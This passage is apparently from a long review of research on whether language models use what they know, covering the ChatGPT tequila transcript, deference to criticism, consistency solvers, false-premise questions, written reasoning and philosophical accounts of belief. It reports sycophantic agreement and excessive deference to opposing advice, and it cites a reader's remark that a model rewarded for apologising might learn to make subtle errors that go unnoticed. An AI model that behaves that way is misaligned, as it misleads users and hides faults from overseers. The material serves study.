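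The user suspected the third cause, reasoning that people don't like answers that admit a mistake. The transcript only partly fits this explanation. ChatGPT immediately agreed that tequila contains no sugar, as an agreeable model would, but then repeated the claim the user had just rejected.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated the effects of earlier text and criticism. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. In a second message, they either showed the model its first answer or hid it, and told it the answer and accuracy of another language model, which they had invented. The first model could then change its answer.

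When Google's Gemma 3 12B received opposing advice, it changed its answer in 85.0% of cases if its first answer was hidden, but in only 39.2% if that answer was visible. Without any advice, it never changed a visible answer. In an easier task about even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's correct answer with a wrong one, and it corrected the error in most cases, so simple copying doesn't explain why it kept its visible answers.

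The model also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose it is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

It should therefore keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. But when its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched to this adviser's answer unless its confidence was above 0.96. Even when the adviser was right half the time, and so provided no information, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 0.77. On average, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have.

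The two effects work in opposite directions, which may explain why a chatbot can seem stubborn in one conversation and easily swayed in another. But the experiment doesn't show what causes the deference, because the advice came from a supposed language model rather than a user, and Kumaran and colleagues didn't compare the models with versions from before preference training.

Two tests would help separate the possible causes of the tequila answers. The first would present both statements in a new conversation and ask neutrally whether both can be true. The second would give the original conversation, up to the disputed reply, to a version of the same model from before preference training. The table shows the expected results if one cause were mainly responsible.

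| Main cause | New conversation | Original conversation, before preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reconciliation | Fails | Fails |
| Text already written | Succeeds | Fails |
| Training that rewards agreeable replies | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The causes can combine, so an experimenter would need to compare rates across many runs. The earlier version might also fail because it is bad at conversation, but a few sample dialogues in the prompt could reduce that problem. In some runs, the user could also insist that tequila is full of sugar. If the model's answers followed the user in both directions, that would point to agreeableness. Researchers can't run the second test on ChatGPT as it was in 2022, but they can on open models with published versions from both stages.

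### Consistency imposed from outside

Some researchers have tried to make a model's answers consistent without relying on the model to notice the conflicts. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, give an example of the problem: a model answered that oxygen is colourless, that it is blue, that plants produce it, and that the gas plants produce is green. Their system stores a model's answers in a separate memory and compares them with a list of rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". A program called a constraint solver then changes some answers from true to false, or the reverse, so that this sum is as small as possible:

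$$\lambda \sum_{\text{changed answers}} \text{confidence} \; + \sum_{\text{broken rules}} \text{weight}$$

The first part discourages changes to answers the model was confident about, and the second discourages violations of important rules. $\lambda$ balances the two. In a separate step, the system can show the model its earlier answers. For instance, the model wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but answered correctly when shown its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

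Kassner and colleagues tested this on 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants. With the solver, the answers obeyed 96.0% of the applicable rules, up from 72.5%. The solver also raised an accuracy score that penalizes both missed truths and false alarms from 69.3 to 85.8. Adding relevant reminders raised the score to 86.6.

This success makes consistency look more effective than it is. People had selected the rules and checked that they were correct, so the rules gave the system new information about the world. The researchers also used the same rules to derive many of the test's correct answers, so a solver that enforces those rules will agree with those answers more often.

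Even with mostly correct rules, the solver made some answers worse. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Under several rules, those answers counted as weak evidence that a rat is a cat. The combined evidence outweighed the model's correct answer, and the solver changed it to "a rat is a cat".

The tequila example would also go wrong. Suppose the model is 0.8 confident that tequila is sweet and 0.95 confident that it contains no sugar, the rule "if sweet, then it contains sugar" has a weight of 0.9, and $\lambda$ is 1. The solver would reject the statement that tequila is sweet, because that has the lowest penalty, 0.8. If the model were only 0.7 confident that tequila contains no sugar, the solver would instead mark tequila as containing sugar. The solver can reject either statement, but it can't separate two senses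 of "sweet".

More recent methods build consistency into training. LoCo-LMs, a 2025 method described in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), trains a model so that its beliefs are more likely to obey given logical rules. *Position* (2026) proposes a general version that trains a model on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for inconsistency between its answers.

A penalty of this kind falls as the model's answers become more consistent, even if they become less accurate. If the answers about sweetness and sugar are independent, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05, they obey the rule with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.24. Raising the probability of sugar to 0.9 increases this to 0.92, and so does lowering the probability of sweetness to about 0.08. The first change makes the model wrong about sugar and the second makes it wrong about whether people call tequila sweet, but the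 actual error is in the rule.

Making a model accurate therefore takes more than making it consistent. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes one method that fine-tunes models on logical questions together with relevant facts from a database. Inconsistency is still a useful warning, since two contradictory statements can't both be true. But consistency proves little, because false claims can also agree with each other. A model could claim, without contradicting itself, that sugar survives distillation, makes tequila sweet and is missing from nutrition tables by mistake.

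Chan and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 2B, to write explanations that reconcile two statements. When the model answered without thinking first, the training raised its accuracy on murder mysteries from 38.4% to as much as 43.5%, and on 191 detective puzzles from 22.5% to as much as 24.6%, a gain of about four puzzles. Without this training, the model scored 57.2% on the murder mysteries when it did think first. They present the experiment only as a proof of concept and didn't report whether the training made the model better at reconciling statements.

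Training a model to admit mistakes could also backfire. One reader of the tequila transcript pointed out that a model might learn to make subtle errors, because it would be rewarded if nobody noticed them and rewarded for apologising if somebody did.

### Questions with a false premise

The contradiction can also be between a user's question and what the model knows. "Why does distillation add sugar to tequila?" assumes that distillation adds sugar, and a model that knows it doesn't should reject the assumption before answering. To do so, it has to notice the conflict without being asked to look for one. *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that newer models easily handle the simple cases that earlier ones failed, so it hides the false assumption in questions that require several facts.

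Reasoning in writing helps models only a little. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested widely used models on questions containing assumptions about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models were 2 to 11% more accurate than others, but still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false assumptions. The results also depended on how strongly a question expressed its assumption, even though this has no bearing on whether the assumption is true.

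A model that leaves a false assumption unchallenged may not know that it is false. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for evidence of such knowledge inside Minerva-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model corrected a falsehood when a prompt invited it to, but often accepted the same kind of falsehood when a question assumed it. Over 125 prompts it made 29 errors, and in 25 of them the correct word was readable in its activations even though its answer stated the falsehood. As with other readings of activations, this doesn't show that the model had registered the conflict. The correct word might be active only because it is closely associated with the subject.

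Other models seem not to detect the problem at all. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models on 1,000 questions from an online forum, half of which rested on a false assumption. Measures of the models' confidence in their answers barely distinguished the two halves, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the models directly about the premises helped little. Qwen 2.5 7B's average soundness score was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for those with a false assumption.

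The same work supports the earlier suspicion that probes trained on the SelfAware collection partly learned to recognise the questions' style. Most of their success didn't carry over to the forum questions, which all come from the same source.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested several methods for getting models to reject false assumptions. Across four benchmarks, better rejection of false assumptions consistently reduced accuracy on questions whose assumptions were true. Suppose that one question in ten has a false assumption, and that a method raises accuracy on those from 50 to 80% but lowers it on the others from 90 to 85%. Overall accuracy then falls from 86 to 84.5%. In the paper's tests, the loss came mainly from the fact-checking step, which often rejected true assumptions because it couldn't verify them. A model that fails to recall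 a fact can thus reject a sound question, even if it is good at spotting conflicts among the facts it does recall.

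## What written reasoning repairs and what it leaves

Many of the failures described so far become rarer when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. GPT-4o, for example, missed most of Yang and colleagues' two-hop questions when it had to answer immediately, but got more than nine in ten right when it could reason in writing first. Writing makes a recalled fact easier to use, but the model still has to recall the right facts, apply them correctly and base its answer on them.

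### A written fact becomes input

Take the question "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" and a model that knows she was born in October. To answer "yes" immediately, the network has to find October early enough to leave some layers for working out that October, the tenth month, is even. Those later layers also have to accept October in whatever form the earlier ones produced it. If the model writes the month down first, the process is different:

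1. In one pass through its layers, the network recalls "October", which takes only a single fact.
2. The program adds "October" to the text.
3. In the next pass, "October" enters at the first layer as an ordinary word, in the form the network met throughout its training. Every layer can now work on it.
4. The network only has to judge whether October is even, which is again a single step.

This removes both obstacles that researchers suspected in two-hop questions. Writing also adds computation. A network with 32 layers makes 32 updates in sequence before producing its first token. If it writes 20 tokens before the answer, information can pass through up to 21 × 32 = 672 updates.

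Adding layers may help less. In Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, Mor Geva explains that bigger models tend to use the first half of their layers to extract a single fact, however many layers they have. Nothing in training pushes them to use fewer layers for this.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured the effect of written reasoning in a sequel to their study of invented biographies. They used small models trained on five varied biographies of each of 100,000 people, which could recall nearly every birth date and 98% of the fields of study. They then trained these models on questions that required one step beyond recall. The training questions covered up to half of the people, and the test questions covered the other half. Some questions were about birth months. Others used a made-up "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 for each of 100 fields of study, in which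 Communications scored 28 and Music 99.

Some models were trained only on direct answers, and others on a mixture in which half the examples stated the relevant facts first ("Communications; Music. -71"). The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on examples about 50,000 people.

| Question | Guessing | Direct, trained on direct answers | Direct, trained on the mixture | Facts written first |
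|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| What remains when the field's luckiness is divided by 5? | 20.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 99.3 |
| Which of two people has the luckier field? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| How much luckier is one person's field? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

Even the easiest question, which only required sorting twelve months into odd and even, took far more training than it should have. After training on 10,000 people, the models that answered directly were right 75.9% of the time. Neither practice in written reasoning nor extra training in recalling the facts improved direct answers much.

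When the models wrote the month first, nearly all their remaining mistakes came from recalling it wrongly. After training on 10,000 people, one model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. It scored 94.2%, close to the 95.5% it would have scored if it always judged correctly when the month was right and guessed otherwise (0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5).

The luckiness results probably overstate the difficulty of using a known fact. The scores appeared only in the training questions, so a model that answered directly had to learn them from a name and a final result, without seeing the field of study that connects the two. It may never have learned that Music scores 99. The month results are only slightly better, because a model trained only on biographies has not read that October is the tenth month either.

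GPT-4 could give celebrities' individual birth dates 99% of the time but often failed to compare them without written steps. When Allen-Zhu and Li asked it which of two celebrities was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950 and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that it did worse on the older group because it had seen less text about them. But birth dates within one decade are also closer together, so knowing roughly when someone lived helps less.

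Written reasoning can't supply a fact that the model has no way to recall from the question. All the original biographies began with the person's name. Given every other detail about a person, the models could almost never produce even the first name unless they had been trained on biographies that put some details before the name. GPT-4 had the same trouble with *Pride and Prejudice*, correctly predicting the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time.

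When asked for the Bible verse before a given one, GPT-4 wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one, and recalled the verse with that number. This gets around the difficulty of reverse recall because web pages print verse numbers both before and after the text. A model can also write down several candidate answers and check each in the direction it learned the fact, which may be how thinking helped GPT-5 with WikiProfile's reverse questions.

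### Why writing helps with a single fact

None of this explains Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking helps with questions that need only one fact. Gekhman and colleagues identified two causes in *Thinking to Recall* (2026). One is that the extra tokens act as a "computational buffer", letting the network do more computation whatever their content. The other is "factual priming", in which the model writes down related facts that lead it towards the answer.

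Priming resembles the encoding test in WikiProfile, which supplied an article's text as a cue. A model that first writes what it can recall about the band Love and Money produces a rough version of that text. Elhelo and colleagues' evidence that written reasoning draws on the components for several question formats is consistent with this.

The related facts can also be wrong. *Thinking to Recall* reports that favouring lines of reasoning without hallucinated facts improves accuracy. This is consistent with priming, but the same weak recall may instead cause both the false statement and the wrong answer. The method also requires some way to check the statements.

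Current models may not use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added the phrase "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already reason before answering. The phrase improved their recall on two sets of trivia questions, but not their mathematics. The gains were small, at 1.1% and 1.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The proposed explanation is that training rewarded the models for reasoning well on mathematical problems and did less to teach them how to search their memory.

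### Incomplete lists and misapplied rules

Some short questions depend on many facts at once. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) introduces 4,800 multiple-choice questions of this kind, built from 1,183 lists. One requires the model to know all 88 officially recognised constellations, sort them into groups, count each group and compare the counts, but the model isn't told that it needs a complete list.

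The researchers distinguish three places where a model can fail:

- Completeness: whether the model has all the facts on the list.
- Awareness: whether it identifies which facts the question requires.
- Application: whether it sorts, counts and compares them correctly.

To measure completeness, they asked for the lists themselves and scored each attempt by

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct items listed}}{\text{items listed} + \text{items on the true list}}$$

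A model that named 50 of the 88 constellations and 12 that don't exist would score 100/150, or 67%. Eleven open models averaged between 5% and 37%. On the multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 10% to 12.5%, they scored between 16% and 44%.

The researchers then gave the models various kinds of help. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
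| None | 31.9 |
| Model first lists the items it considers relevant | 33.3 |
| Prompt contains the complete list | 33.9 |
| Chain of thought | 34.1 |
| Model lists the items and uses a chain of thought | 34.4 |
| Prompt contains the complete list, and model uses a chain of thought | 46.8 |

The complete list alone added 2.0 points and the chain of thought alone added 2.2, but together they added 14.9. This makes sense if most questions need both. A model that counts carefully still gets the wrong total if half the constellations are missing from its list, and a complete list is of little use if the model can't work through it.

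Even with both kinds of help, the models got more than half of the questions wrong. Some of these errors may have come from missing facts rather than a failure to apply known ones, because the list of names didn't include the group each constellation belongs to. Supplying the list also told the models which list was relevant, so this comparison can't separate the effect of having a complete list from the effect of knowing which list to use.

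A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 65.2% correctly with a chain of thought. The researchers read 100 of its mistakes and attributed 42 to incomplete facts, 38 to application and 17 to awareness. The other three came from flaws in the test.

KnowledgeBerg also reports almost no correlation (0.002) between how well a model listed the items and whether it answered the question correctly. A Mistral model with 24 billion weights produced some of the best lists but answered only 19.9% of the questions correctly, fewer than a Qwen model with under a billion weights. The scoring counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, which may explain part of this. Multiple choice also lets a model find the right option without the whole list.

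More writing did not always help. All eleven models improved by about 3 to 4 points when they attempted each question 16 times and took the most common answer, but they got worse by about as much when they criticised and revised their own answer three times. A model that criticises its answer using the same incomplete facts can replace a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

### Facts that never come up

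A written chain of thought can leave out relevant facts that the model knows. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected science questions with a hidden flaw, mostly written by students. One question asks for the $F_1$ score of a classifier with 95% accuracy, 90% precision and 85% recall on data with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. These figures can't all be right. A classifier that misses 15% of the positive cases is wrong on at least 7.5% of all cases, so its accuracy is at most 92.5%. GPT-4 put the numbers into the formula and answered 0.874. When asked whether the question had a problem, it explained that the figures were inconsistent.

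The researchers tested four models on 1,000 such questions. The table shows how often each model recognised the flaw, in percent.

| Model | Asked only to answer | Told to mention any issue that prevents an answer | Asked whether there is an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |

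They call the difference between the first and last columns the know-act gap. They also compared 646 pairs of GPT-4's responses in which it noticed the flaw only when asked. In about 35% of the pairs, the response that missed the flaw went straight to the arithmetic. For example, one question said that Jake got 561 club cards from decks containing 543, then returned 111. GPT-4 answered that 93 club cards were now in the deck. In another 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest.

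The last column probably overstates what the models know, because every question had a flaw and a model that always reported a problem would score 100%. The scoring may also be too strict in places. One flawed question asked how many bits a hexadecimal digit needs and offered 1, 2 and 8. A model the researchers trained answered 4, which is correct but not among the options, and they list this among its errors.

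To try to close the gap, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 72B on its own responses, so that it would first produce a marker for either "diagnose the question" or "answer it" and then continue accordingly. When asked only to answer, the trained model recognised 67.8% of the flaws, up from 10.8% before training. The training added no outside facts, so apparently the untrained model could already detect many of the flaws but did not check for them.

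A version trained on GPT's responses chose "diagnose" for 54% of the flawed questions but also, wrongly, for 20% of the sound questions in one standard benchmark and 32% in another. It usually answered those sound questions anyway.

### Sound steps that miss the answer

A model can also state every fact it needs correctly and still give the wrong answer. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, give an example from the small model Qwen 3 8B. The question was which film, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, has the director who was born first. The model wrote that Norman Jewison, born in 1926, directed *Moonstruck*, that Nicole Holofcener, born in 1960, directed *Please Give*, and that Jewison was therefore born earlier, but it then answered *Please Give*.

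The researchers call it a local-global gap when the evidence and earlier steps support each step of a response, but the steps together don't answer the question or don't lead to the answer given. They gave three models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, 866 questions from three multi-hop benchmarks. Each prompt included the evidence, so the models didn't have to recall anything. People then judged every step of the 2,598 responses.

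They found 145 cases of the gap. In 69 of them, the steps established the right answer but the model gave a different one, as with the two films. In 51, the steps led to something the question hadn't asked for, and in 25 they stopped too early. The gap appeared in 132 of the 484 wrong answers, or 27%. Unsupported steps were more common and appeared in 539 responses.

Software that checks each claim against the evidence mostly misses the gap between knowing a fact and applying it, because there is no false claim to find. When set to wrongly flag at most 5% of the good responses, the best of three such programs caught 11% of the cases. A language model asked only whether the steps supported the final answer caught 57% of the cases in which they did not. Another, asked whether the steps addressed the question, caught 67% of the cases in which they did not.

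### Testing the rule and its use separately

Two studies tried to measure application directly by testing both whether a model knows a rule and whether it uses it. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on clinical reasoning. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with severe kidney disease takes metformin, a diabetes drug, at a dose that is dangerous for her. The main task asks whether the case implies, contradicts or leaves open the statement that the treatment should control her blood sugar and protect her kidneys. Separate questions test the underlying knowledge, such as whether this dose is unsafe in severe kidney disease.

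The models answered 91.8% of the knowledge questions correctly but only 25% of the main tasks. On tasks that required combining a drug, a dose and a diagnosis, they answered 4% correctly. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but lack the internal structure to apply it.

The score of 25% is below the 33% expected from guessing among three options, which suggests that the models were following a different rule from the one behind the answer key. The key is doubtful. The study defines a contradiction as two statements that can't both be true. In one group of tasks, patients improve after taking a drug, there is no comparison group, and the statement claims that the drug works. The key marks this as a contradiction, but the drug may well work, so by the study's definition the correct answer is that the case leaves the matter open. A model that correctly applied the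 point about comparison groups and gave that answer would be marked wrong.

The knowledge questions were also much easier. The model was given the reasoning and only had to judge whether it was correct, so the questions tested recognition, and guessing would score 50%. Each of the four kinds of task had ten cases, all built from templates, so a single flaw in a template would affect many results.

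Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, started from the way exams work for people. If a student can define a haiku, a teacher usually assumes that the student can recognise one, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways and a correct definition rules those out. Let $f^*$ be the correct way of sorting examples of a concept, $f$ the model's way, and $S$ a set of test questions that only a person who understands the concept would get right. A model has "potemkin understanding" if

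$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*$$

The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades without houses behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when asked to complete a poem in it, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing an example of it and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also got about 27% of the questions wrong when deciding whether something was an example. The published failure rate for those questions is 55% because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would count as 100% failure.

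These rates are high, but they may not be as inhuman as the study claims. It gives examples of mistakes that people wouldn't make, but it doesn't report how people scored on the same test. Many people can define a sonnet but can't write a good line of iambic pentameter. In the psychology questions, the models had to find biases in online forum posts, and experts may disagree about the answers. The formal definition is also very strict, because a single mistake anywhere makes $f$ different from $f^*$.

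A second experiment checked models against their own answers, so it needed no outside judge. Researchers had a model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation to classify what it had written. GPT-4o's classification conflicted with its original answer 32% of the time. For OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer, the rate was only about 2%. But written reasoning brought no such improvement in using the concepts. DeepSeek-R1 was somewhat better than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first, at recognising examples, about equal at writing them and worse at editing them. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates don't describe current ones.

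### Whether the failures are architectural

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, attributes such failures to the way language models are built and trained, and expects them to persist as models grow. The main example is Claude Sonnet 4, which said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method perfectly and got the same comparison right as an illustration. Zhang gives three reasons:

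1. The numbers that represent a token at the first layer average over all its uses. The digits in "9.11" may belong to a decimal or to a software version, which makes it hard to treat them consistently as a quantity.
2. Feed-forward networks can only approximate exact operations such as multiplication.
3. Training treats an explanation of a method and an example of its use as separate pieces of text to predict. Nothing makes the explanation guide the use.

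The point about approximation matters less than it seems, because a network only has to get close enough to pick the right token, and each step is small if it writes out a multiplication digit by digit. Zhang cites a supporting proof that a network with a fixed number of layers can solve only a limited class of problems in one pass, but with enough written steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit of corresponding size can. Zhang regards written reasoning as a way to work around the limitation without removing it, and restricts the argument to models that work without written reasoning. Little follows from it, therefore, about what a model can do when it reasons in writing.

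The separation of explanation and use fits the know-act gap and the potemkin results well, but it is an effect of training, and different training can change it. Ahn and colleagues raised Qwen's recognition of flawed questions sixfold without changing its architecture, and in the networks trained on a made-up world, practice determined which facts the upper layers could use. Compared with GPT-4o, o3-mini also agreed more often with its own examples, which counts against a fixed limit. However, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in another of Mancoridis and colleagues' tests, in which each model graded its own answers to new questions about a concept, so written reasoning has evidently not removed the problem.

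### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model can reach a correct answer by some means other than the steps it writes. Chu and colleagues found 28 correct answers whose written steps either addressed something else or didn't establish the answer. So even when a model writes correct steps and then a correct answer, the steps may not have led to the answer.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, sets out three explanations of why written reasoning helps. The text's content may help directly, the text may only give the network more computation, or the reasoning may take place in the activations, with the text as a partial report. Wang favours the third as a working assumption, and cites studies in which, before a model had written the relevant reasoning, its activations could be used to predict whether its answer would be correct. In other studies,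 changing a few internal features improved a model's reasoning without any written steps. There is also evidence that extra computation helps, since on some tasks meaningless filler text preserves much of the benefit.

Wang acknowledges that most experiments change the text, the activations and the amount of computation together, and that which of these helps may depend on the task. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, the content of the text clearly mattered. Adding a few filler words before the answer made no noticeable difference, but writing the field of study first raised accuracy from near guessing to almost 100%. Those networks couldn't get the answer any other way, whereas a large model that could have answered directly may write the same steps without needing them.

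Standard benchmarks often don't force a model to use every step. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, gave three recent models multi-hop questions along with the evidence for each step. They then removed the evidence for one step at a time and measured how often a correct answer was lost:

$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{removals that make answer } i \text{ wrong}}{\text{removals tried on question } i}$$

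Here $N$ is the number of questions the model got right with all the evidence, and BNR stands for "behavioural necessity rate". If every step's evidence were necessary, the rate would be 100%. It was 17 to 27% on the three benchmarks that Chu and colleagues also used.

This doesn't prove that the models skipped a step, because removing a fact from the prompt doesn't remove it from the weights. A model that knows who Alan Reed's son was can supply the missing link itself. To prevent this, Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 of the questions with invented names and added false trails that led to other answers. The models still answered 69 to 84% of these correctly when given all the evidence, and the rate rose to 94%.

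These experiments test whether a model needs the evidence in its prompt, not whether it relies on the steps it writes. To test that, Wang proposes changing the meaning of one written step while keeping the amount of computation the same. In the example of Anya's birthday, an experimenter would replace "October" with "September" in the model's own reasoning and let it continue. If the model then answers that her birth month is odd, the written word determined the answer, but if it still answers "even", the answer came from somewhere else.

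## What would count as knowing

Suppose a model always states Anya's birth month correctly but never uses it to answer anything else. Some people would say that the model knows the month but is bad at using it, while others would say it doesn't know the month. More experiments won't settle this, because the two groups disagree about what knowing requires.

The case against the model is a short argument:

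1. Whoever knows a fact uses it in inferences where it matters.
2. The model does not use the fact in such inferences.
3. Therefore, the model does not know the fact.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### People who fail to use what they know

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this "Moses illusion" in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). Their participants made the error even though they had been told that some questions might contain a mistake. They did not make it when the question named Richard Nixon instead of Moses, so people seem to miss a wrong name only if it is close enough in meaning to the right one.

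Psychologists use the term "knowledge neglect" for when people fail to apply stored knowledge that would expose an error. In *Creating Illusions of Knowledge* (2013), Lisa Fazio and colleagues had people answer general-knowledge questions and later read stories that contradicted some of their correct answers. On a final test, people sometimes gave the false answer from a story to a question they had got right earlier.

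Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) describes a man who believes that a flame can ignite petrol and that the match in his hand is burning. He doesn't want to die, but he holds the match near a fuel tank to see whether the tank is empty. We would normally say that he knew the danger but didn't think of it.

Cherniak also argues that no finite mind could draw every consequence of what it believes. Using a truth table to check whether 100 unrelated beliefs are consistent means going through $2^{100}$ rows, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. At a billion rows per second, that would take about 40 trillion years. Cherniak therefore requires a believer to make some, but not all, of the inferences that would seem useful to it.

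If "uses it" means "always uses it", the first premise is false, because nobody would know anything by that standard. A more plausible version is that anyone who knows a fact uses it in enough of the inferences where it matters. The second premise must then be that the model uses the fact in too few of them.

### How much use is enough

The answer depends on which inferences one counts. GPT-4o answered 7.6% of Yang and colleagues' two-hop questions without written steps and 92.8% with them, counting only questions for which it knew both facts. If a share $w$ of the occasions for using these facts leaves room for writing, the model's overall rate of success is

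$$U = 0.928\,w + 0.076\,(1 - w)$$

This crosses 50% when $w$ is about one half. The same model would therefore pass or fail depending on how people use it, and the 50% threshold is arbitrary.

Comparing models with people supports counting the written steps. Someone who needs ten seconds and a piece of paper to work out which of two friends is older still knows both birthdays. By this standard, the second premise is false for most of the facts in Yang and colleagues' test. It is more plausible for the facts that Dai and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered only 39% of the chaining questions even when it reasoned in writing. The argument can therefore show that a particular model doesn't know particular facts, but not that language models in general know nothing.

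The tequila conversation is harder to excuse than the Moses illusion. People who answered "two" usually see their mistake as soon as someone mentions Noah. ChatGPT said that tequila contains no sugar and then, in the same reply, repeated that it has a relatively high sugar content. This suggests a narrower premise, that someone who knows a simple fact will not contradict it right after stating it. People mostly meet that standard.

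Even so, the failure does not show whether ChatGPT lacked the fact or had it and failed to apply it. Whether the second case counts as knowledge depends on which account of knowledge one accepts.

### Answers, information and inference

The most lenient accounts don't require inference. On a reliabilist view, which Alvin Goldman made prominent with *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), knowledge depends on whether a belief comes from a process that usually produces true ones. A model that says tequila has no sugar in 98 of 100 new conversations could therefore know it, however badly it then reasons about cocktails. The 2022 transcript doesn't provide such a count, and ChatGPT was clearly unreliable within that one conversation.

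Reliability also depends on the kind of question. A model may be nearly perfect at choosing an answer from a list but poor at producing one itself. Philosophers call this the generality problem: one can describe the process behind any belief more or less broadly, and different descriptions give different rates of success.

Another lenient view is that a model knows whatever information its weights carry. On this view, if ChatGPT's weights encoded what happens to the sugar in agave, it knew throughout the conversation that tequila is sugar-free. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives two counterexamples. People can learn about the world from a dictionary and about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. A model does far more with its information than snow does, but that is a reason to look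 at how the model uses it.

Stephen Stich set a stricter requirement in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). He argued that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Many states in the mind carry information but can't combine so freely, and he called them subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. For example, a speaker's mind may contain a rule of grammar that the speaker has never heard of. Suppose this speaker comes to believe that if the rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. The speaker will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule guides speech but isn't available for reasoning.

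The count that let Claude Sonnet 4.5 break its lines at the right width closely matched such a state until the model was asked about it. ChatGPT's information about sugar matches less well. ChatGPT didn't use it to make the inference about sweetness, but did use it to explain how tequila is made. Stich treated openness to inference as a matter of degree, and on his account this information was at best partly open.

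### Divided beliefs and in-between beliefs

David Lewis described a contradiction in his own beliefs in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments and that different fragments guided him in different situations, so he never used all three beliefs at once.

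Andy Egan argued in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that such divisions can help a mind with limited powers. If people automatically accept much of what they seem to see, they will form some false beliefs, and a divided system of belief can keep those errors from spreading to the rest of their beliefs.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed the idea further in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021). They represent a person's beliefs as a table that lists the information available to the person for each task. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but they immediately agree that "dreamt" is one. A single list of beliefs would have to either include or omit the fact that "dreamt" ends in "mt". The table can include it for the task of checking a word but not for the task of finding one.

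On this account, ChatGPT could use the fact that tequila contains no sugar when replying to a user who had just said so, but not when explaining why tequila sweetens a drink. Whether it knew the fact therefore has no answer unless we specify a purpose. The argument's first premise then fails in a new way, because a person can also have a fact available for one task but not for another.

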